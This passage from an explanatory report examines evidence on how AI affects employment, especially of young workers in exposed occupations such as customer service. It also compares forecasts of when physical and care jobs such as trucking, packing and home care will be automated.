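Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from years before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries. Over-hiring in technology also explains little of it. In a slightly different sample, the gap is 19.3 points overall, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms.

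Allowing for education halves the gap, and with all three allowances it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Whether that weakens the case against AI depends on why education matters. If young graduates are doing badly because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, the smaller figure is better. But if language models are best at what colleges teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so a range of roughly 8 to 18 points is a fairer summary than either end.

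The evidence on remote work is also less settled than the table suggests. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found the link with AI.

The age pattern is weaker evidence for an AI effect than it first appears. The researchers use older workers as a check because a shock to a whole occupation should hurt them too. But cautious firms tend to stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and 22-year-olds depend on hiring more than 45-year-olds do. Hiring and departures have both fallen across the American economy since 2022.

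The comparison can also overstate job losses, because some workers may enter the comparison group instead of exposed occupations. Suppose each group would have 100 young workers, but five become warehouse workers rather than support agents. The exposed group then has 95 and the comparison group 105, so the measured shortfall is 9.5 percent, although exposed occupations lost only 5 percent of their young workers and nobody is out of work.

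### Other data, smaller effects

US national surveys show a much smaller gap in the same direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth of young workers' jobs fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could be chance. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Some of the discrepancy comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The payroll sample also leans towards large firms that have survived since 2021, and it cannot include a graduate who joins a new company. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that estimates which allow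 for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

Unemployment has barely changed. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant change since ChatGPT's release in the gap between the unemployment rates of the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30 percent with no coverage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June to August 2026, when new graduates search for work and AI was more widespread than in any earlier summer. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of either older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

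This result does not contradict the payroll data, because unemployment rates count only people who want work and have none. They miss a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now works in a shop, and one who stays on at university. They are therefore a better measure of immediate hardship than of which occupations are closing to beginners.

Evidence from abroad is mixed. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young people in exposed work in both Britain and the United States, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so any slowdown in hiring earlier that year must have had another cause.

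The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish registers of everyone's earnings and hours to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Their earnings and hours did not change detectably, and the estimates rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. This is a better test than an occupation-wide exposure score because it identifies which workers use AI. But the data end in 2024, and any effect on hiring would show up least among people who already had jobs.

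In the United States, too, pay has moved less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in inflation-adjusted base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Pay rose slightly more slowly for people of all ages who stayed in exposed jobs, and young people's starting pay had no clear relation to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, commission, overtime and tips, so firms could have cut these without the data showing it. The expertise model predicts higher pay in some exposed jobs and lower pay in others, and these effects may be cancelling out. It may also be too soon to see a change, since employers rarely cut wages and the wage changes that Autor and Thompson measured took place over four decades.

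### Customer service

Customer service is the largest interpersonal occupation in the most exposed group. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, employment of representatives has fallen noticeably since November 2022 in the 22 to 25 and 26 to 30 age groups and has grown in every older group. The decline extends to a higher age than in exposed occupations generally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in occupations where few workers have degrees, and suggest that experience protects these workers less than it protects graduates.

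This looks odd beside the support-agent experiment, where the AI assistant helped new agents most. If software lets a beginner perform like someone with six months' experience, firms should want to hire more beginners. But a firm that needs fewer agents will usually cut hiring before it dismisses people. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents, 30 leave each year, and software takes over a tenth of the calls. The firm can hire 20 people that year instead of 30, so hiring drops by a third without layoffs. New agents are also more exposed because they usually start on the routine questions that software handles best.

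The figures cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes in a single occupation. Companies have been moving customer support abroad for decades, and those jobs no longer appear in American payroll data. Still, customer service fits the pattern expected of automation better than most occupations. Its main tasks appear in companies' automated AI traffic, and employment is falling among its youngest workers but not among older ones.

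### Warehouses, cleaning and care

Employment in jobs with low exposure has mostly grown. In the payroll data, employment in the three least exposed groups of occupations, which include cleaners, packers, drivers and nurses, grew by 5 to 16 percent in every age band from late 2022 to June 2026. Among home health aides, it grew most for workers aged 22 to 25. Among stock clerks, employment had little relation to age.

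Employment growth in these jobs generally shows no clear order by age, whereas it should be faster among young people if those who could not find office work were crowding in. Home health aides are the exception, but the growth of the youngest group there may simply reflect demand for care. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, though this measure misses people who fail to get office jobs and take a first job as an aide. There is no sign yet that pay in low-exposure work is falling relative to other work, as extra applicants would tend to make it do.

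Employment can also fall in occupations with little exposure to language models. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 3.6 percent in the year to mid-2026, while employment of men the same age grew by 1.1 percent. Women in this group work mostly in cleaning and health care, and men in manual labour. AI is an unlikely cause, since hardly anyone in these jobs uses it.

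The exposure scores behind these studies measure what a language model can do with text, so the results are not evidence about robots. A warehouse packer counts as barely exposed, even though packing is one of the few jobs where robots already compete on cost. Growing employment in packing and cleaning shows that employers still wanted people for the work up to 2026, but not that machines can't do it. Similarly, healthy hiring of support agents in 2021 did not show that software couldn't answer customers.

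Using these jobs as the comparison group will also become a problem as robots spread. If machines began to replace packers and drivers, employment in the less exposed occupations would fall, the gap between office and physical work would narrow, and AI would appear to be doing less harm to office workers. Researchers would need a different comparison group, or records of which firms had bought robots, like those used in studies of industrial robots.

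Much of the change would not show up in the data in any case. The ADP figures cover full-time employees, mostly at larger firms, whereas many aides work part-time and many taxi drivers are self-employed. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point or more among the most exposed quarter of workers, which is about 400,000 people. Waymo's cars do the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers, so the number of driverless taxis could grow many times over before the effect on jobs showed up in such a survey.

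## Forecasts of when physical and interpersonal jobs will be automated

Employment surveys would miss even a large increase in driverless taxis, so drivers who want to know whether their jobs will last another ten years need a forecast. Some forecasters ask AI researchers when a machine will be able to do a job. Government statisticians project how many people will hold that job, and economists model what would happen if machines took over a given share of all work. A prediction that machines will be able to drive trucks by 2027 and a projection that trucking will add jobs until 2035 can both be right.

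### What AI researchers predicted

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers about when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Each respondent considered four tasks and, for each one, gave three pairs of a year and the probability that the task would be feasible by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve for each task reaches 50 percent.

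| Milestone | Forecast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Within ten years | 95% success with T-shirts, 75% with items such as jeans, at a fifth of a person's speed or less |
| Wire a new home | 2040 | Robots insert rigid plugs that are within easy reach |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2045 | Done |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November |
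| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Not reached |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | Not reached |

The mathematics forecasts were about 20 years too late. The laundry forecast looks reasonable so far, with seven years left to make robots faster and better at handling jeans.

The last two rows make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, yet the second date is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap and suspect the wording of the questions. Wording also affected the forecast for tasks. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put even odds on machines doing every task within 17 years, while those asked for the probability by a given year put the same odds at 34 years. The forecast for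 every task had also moved 13 years earlier since a similar survey in 2022. A date from a survey like this could easily be off by decades.

The researchers may also have overrated the difficulty of work like their own. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last automated, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), then scientific jobs (77). Computer programmers now have the highest coverage of any occupation in Anthropic's usage data.

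In an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), researchers expected AI to outperform people at two jobs closer to semi-routine work: driving trucks by 2027 and working in retail by 2031. The truck date is probably too early, since driverless trucks were only beginning to roll out in 2026 and Aurora had put observers back in its cabs. The retail date is harder to judge because the job combines very different tasks. AI already persuades people better than experts do in text chats, but a shop assistant also has to unpack boxes and find the right size.

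A survey in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked experts what share of human tasks machines could do then and would be able to do in five and ten years. The median answers were 21.5, 40 and 60 percent. The five-year date has passed, but there is no precise way to check that forecast. Anthropic's figure of 80 percent of working time exposed to robots or language models is not directly comparable, because it includes tasks that AI only speeds up and tasks that robots can do only in spaces built for them.

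### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that total American employment will reach 176.2 million in 2035, up 3.5 percent from 2025, after growing 10.9 percent over the previous decade. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) links part of the slowdown to the fall in immigration, so the slower growth is not a sign that the bureau expects AI to displace workers on a large scale.

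Most of the figures for single occupations come from *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), which collected them from the BLS handbook.

| Occupation or group | Projected change, 2025–35 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | +18% (847,300 jobs) | Ageing population, more care at home |
| Electricians | +9% (75,900 jobs) | Electricity demand, including from data centres |
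| Cooks | +7% | |
| Food preparation workers | −3% | Businesses buy ingredients already washed and cut |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% (752,100 jobs) | Automation tools, including AI |

Home care aides alone would account for one in seven of the new jobs. Customer service representatives belong to the office group, which would lose more jobs than any other, and BLS rates their AI exposure "very high". A 4 percent drop over ten years is still mild, about 0.4 percent a year.

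The contrast between cooks and food preparation workers shows that a kitchen task can be automated without putting a robot in the kitchen. A restaurant that buys sliced onions has moved the slicing to a factory, where every onion arrives on the same belt. Forecasts based on whether a robot could work in a restaurant would leave out this kind of automation.

BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, because it has no data on which industries AI would make more productive. If AI raised productivity equally everywhere, output would be higher and the employment projections wouldn't change. BLS also assumes full employment in 2035, so its projections can show workers moving between occupations but can't show mass unemployment. It adjusts its projections for individual occupations to account for new technology only where the evidence is convincing, and it warns that its methods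 are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

The projection for aides is therefore best read as a forecast of demand for care. The number of old people in 2035 is relatively easy to predict because they are all alive now, but the share of their care that people rather than machines will provide is an assumption.

### Jobs at risk within 20 years

Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, rated more than 800 occupations by whether commercially viable machines exist that could do most or all of the work. It concluded that about a fifth of American jobs are highly vulnerable to automation over the next 20 years (Jungco, 2026, *Economists Warn*). The share is about 60 percent in transport and logistics, 51.1 percent in manufacturing, 47.2 percent in hotels and catering, and 40.2 percent in retail.

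A fifth of today's jobs is about 34 million. Nico Palesch, an economist at the company, said that vulnerable jobs would not all be automated even within five years and that firms usually slow hiring before they cut whole departments. He was much more pessimistic about individual workers, saying that a 50-year-old truck driver who loses the job to software is unlikely to find work that is as skilled and pays as well.

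Anthropic projects that robots will take 40 years to become cheaper than people for a tenth of all work, which looks far slower than Oxford Economics' forecast. Part of the difference is that Oxford Economics counts whole jobs that machines could take over, whereas Anthropic counts hours of work for which a robot would be cheaper if prices kept falling at past rates. Anthropic's measure is closer to the decision a haulage company faces, provided that past price declines are a fair guide to the price of driverless systems.

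### Economic scenarios to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model knowledge work, which includes management, professional, sales and office jobs. Firms assign each piece of work, such as reviewing one contract, by the usual cost rule. The economists choose how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces people and how many new tasks it creates. Displaced workers look for jobs outside knowledge work, and unemployment rises if their search takes a long time.

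The results for three sets of assumptions come partly from Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, and partly from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| National output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | Up 0.1 points | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
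| Employment in knowledge work | Little change | −4% | Down more than 20% |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and entering the median answers into the model gave results close to the substantial scenario. About 10 percent of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. The survey measures what the public expects, and most of the public has no special knowledge of AI.

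In the extreme scenario, pay in knowledge work ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs ends up 34 percent higher. For example, AI makes designs and permits cheap, so companies want to build more and compete for construction workers. Anthropic describes call-centre agents having to retrain as electricians or nurses. Economists who reviewed the model disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates effects already visible. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

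The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. A 34 percent rise in the pay of packers and cleaners would make robots as competitive with these workers as a 25 percent cut in the cost of robots would (1 / 1.34 ≈ 0.75). Anthropic estimates that robots that were 20 percent cheaper would be competitive for only 0.8 percent of working time, so higher pay alone would not bring many robots into these jobs by 2030.

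### Will robots spread quickly?

The most optimistic forecasters expect the number of robots to grow as fast as factories can build them. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050. It also reports Elon Musk's price of as little as $20,000 for Tesla's Optimus, which could go on sale to the public by the end of 2027.

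Reaching a billion robots by 2050 would require building about 42 million a year on average, or 42 times the full capacity of Tesla's planned line. Compound growth could make this possible, since a stock of one million that doubles every year passes a billion in ten years. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes a widespread belief in San Francisco that humanoids will do all kinds of physical work, including building more humanoids, causing explosive economic growth. Software strengthens the case for rapid automation, because a better model can improve every robot in a fleet overnight. General models also improved quickly at robot tasks in 2026, and some of that progress came from models not built for robots.

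The best number in support of slower forecasts is the world's stock of industrial robots, which *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026) puts at just over four million. Factories have been installing them since the early 1960s. Morgan Stanley's forecast would require about 250 times as many within 24 years. Doubling the stock every year would also require the supply of motors, batteries, chips and factory buildings to double. If robots can do only nine of the ten steps in making a robot, the supply of people for the tenth step limits the rate of growth.

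Researchers also disagree about whether more data will fix robots' weaknesses. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, calls the idea fundamentally flawed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful, and argued that methods that worked for language don't work for robots. GPT-6 Astra's lead on the RoboDojo leaderboard counts against the claim that these methods don't work for robots at all, but its failures at precision tasks support the weaker claim that they work poorly for some tasks.

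Mass production can't shorten safety testing much, because a maker has to show that a robot rarely fails around people. Firms also replace equipment gradually. If trucks last 12 years and every truck sold from the start of 2028 is driverless, half the fleet would still have drivers at the start of 2034. This delay is shorter where wages cost more than equipment, because a company will scrap a working truck early if it saves more on drivers than the new truck costs. The delay matters more for small hotels, which would have to pay for a robot to replace a few hours of low-paid work a day.

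### The record of past predictions

People have expected household robots for more than 40 years. Under the heading "Robotics is always about a decade away", Bhamidipaty and colleagues chart past forecasts of the arrival of home robots and all-purpose robots, ordered by the date of each forecast. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* that personal robots would need another ten years to find many buyers. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that humanoids would match human ability that year. By November, the best general models could load only a handful of dishes into a simulated dishwasher.

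A list like this may exaggerate how wrong forecasters have been, because people remember a failed promise of a robot butler better than a correct guess about a warehouse arm. Some of the forecasts also come from executives and ministers with something to promote. But nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

Forecasts about language and reasoning have instead tended to be too late. The researchers surveyed for the 2017 paper expected AI to write high-school essays better than people by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones in late 2022. Their forecast of 2024 for translation was about right. Within three years, the mathematics forecasts made in 2023 had proved two decades too late.

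Both kinds of error came partly from assuming that existing methods would determine how fast machines improved. Robot enthusiasts expected programmers to write rules for homes, which Polanyi's paradox made impractical. The researchers surveyed in 2023 knew that language models were improving but didn't expect the same approach, with more training and trial and error, to reach research mathematics so soon. If the methods used in robotics have now changed too, the failed forecasts of 1983 and 2005 are weak evidence about 2035.

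The comparison with mathematics has limits, though. Mathematics meets the conditions for machine learning about as well as any work does, because a computer can check proofs and a model can fail a million times without harming anyone. Packing meets many of those conditions, but caring for a frail person meets few. Forecasts for packing are therefore more likely to prove too cautious than forecasts for personal care.

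Even a correct forecast of when machines will be able to do a job is little help in predicting when the job will disappear. Waymo still had fewer than 4,500 cars in late 2026, six years after it first offered driverless rides to the public.

### Four jobs compared

The table applies each method to four jobs. Where a forecaster covers only a wider group or a similar job, the cell names it.

| | AI researchers (2017) | BLS, 2025–35 | Oxford Economics, next 20 years | Anthropic |
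|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | AI better by 2027 | +3.1% for the transport and warehousing industry | About 60% of transport and logistics jobs vulnerable | Highly exposed to robots |
| Warehouse packer | No date | +3.1% for the same industry | About 60%, as above | Robots can do 97% of the work and already compete on cost |
| Customer service representative | Retail work by 2031 | −4.0% for office support | Estimate covers physical automation | Knowledge jobs fall 4% by 2030 in the middle scenario, over 20% in the extreme one |
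| Home care aide | No date | +18% | No separate figure | Low exposure to today's robots; pay outside knowledge work rises in the scenarios |

The BLS and Oxford Economics forecasts for drivers and packers are compatible only if firms automate slowly or people ship far more goods. If firms automated half of the vulnerable 60 percent by 2035, each unit of freight would need 30 percent less labour. For employment to grow by 3.1 percent, the industry would then have to move 47 percent more goods (1.031 / 0.7 ≈ 1.47). BLS expects online shopping to increase deliveries, but it doesn't base this on a model of driverless trucks.

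The industry figure makes packers' job prospects look better than they are. Packers are a small part of a group that also includes pilots, dispatchers and mechanics, so online shopping could increase the group's employment even as robots reduced the number of packing jobs.

The forecasts all show employment of customer service representatives falling, but at different speeds. The BLS projects that the office group will lose about the same share of its jobs in ten years as knowledge work loses in four years in Anthropic's middle scenario. Software can take over routine calls without anyone buying a machine, so the arguments that hardware and capital will slow automation mostly don't apply. The BLS assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace is also least plausible for customer service, which makes its projected 4 percent decline look too small for this job.

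Home care aides have the most reassuring row, but its sources are not independent, and none of them forecasts what happens to aides if robots improve. BLS assumes ordinary technical progress, Anthropic's scenarios leave out robots, and Anthropic's exposure ratings describe the robots of 2026. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch water, make beds and collect laundry, and staff have time to help residents eat and to talk with them. According to the paper, this depends on making such robots safe. People would still do much of the care in that future, but robots would have taken over the tasks that keep many of today's staff on their feet.
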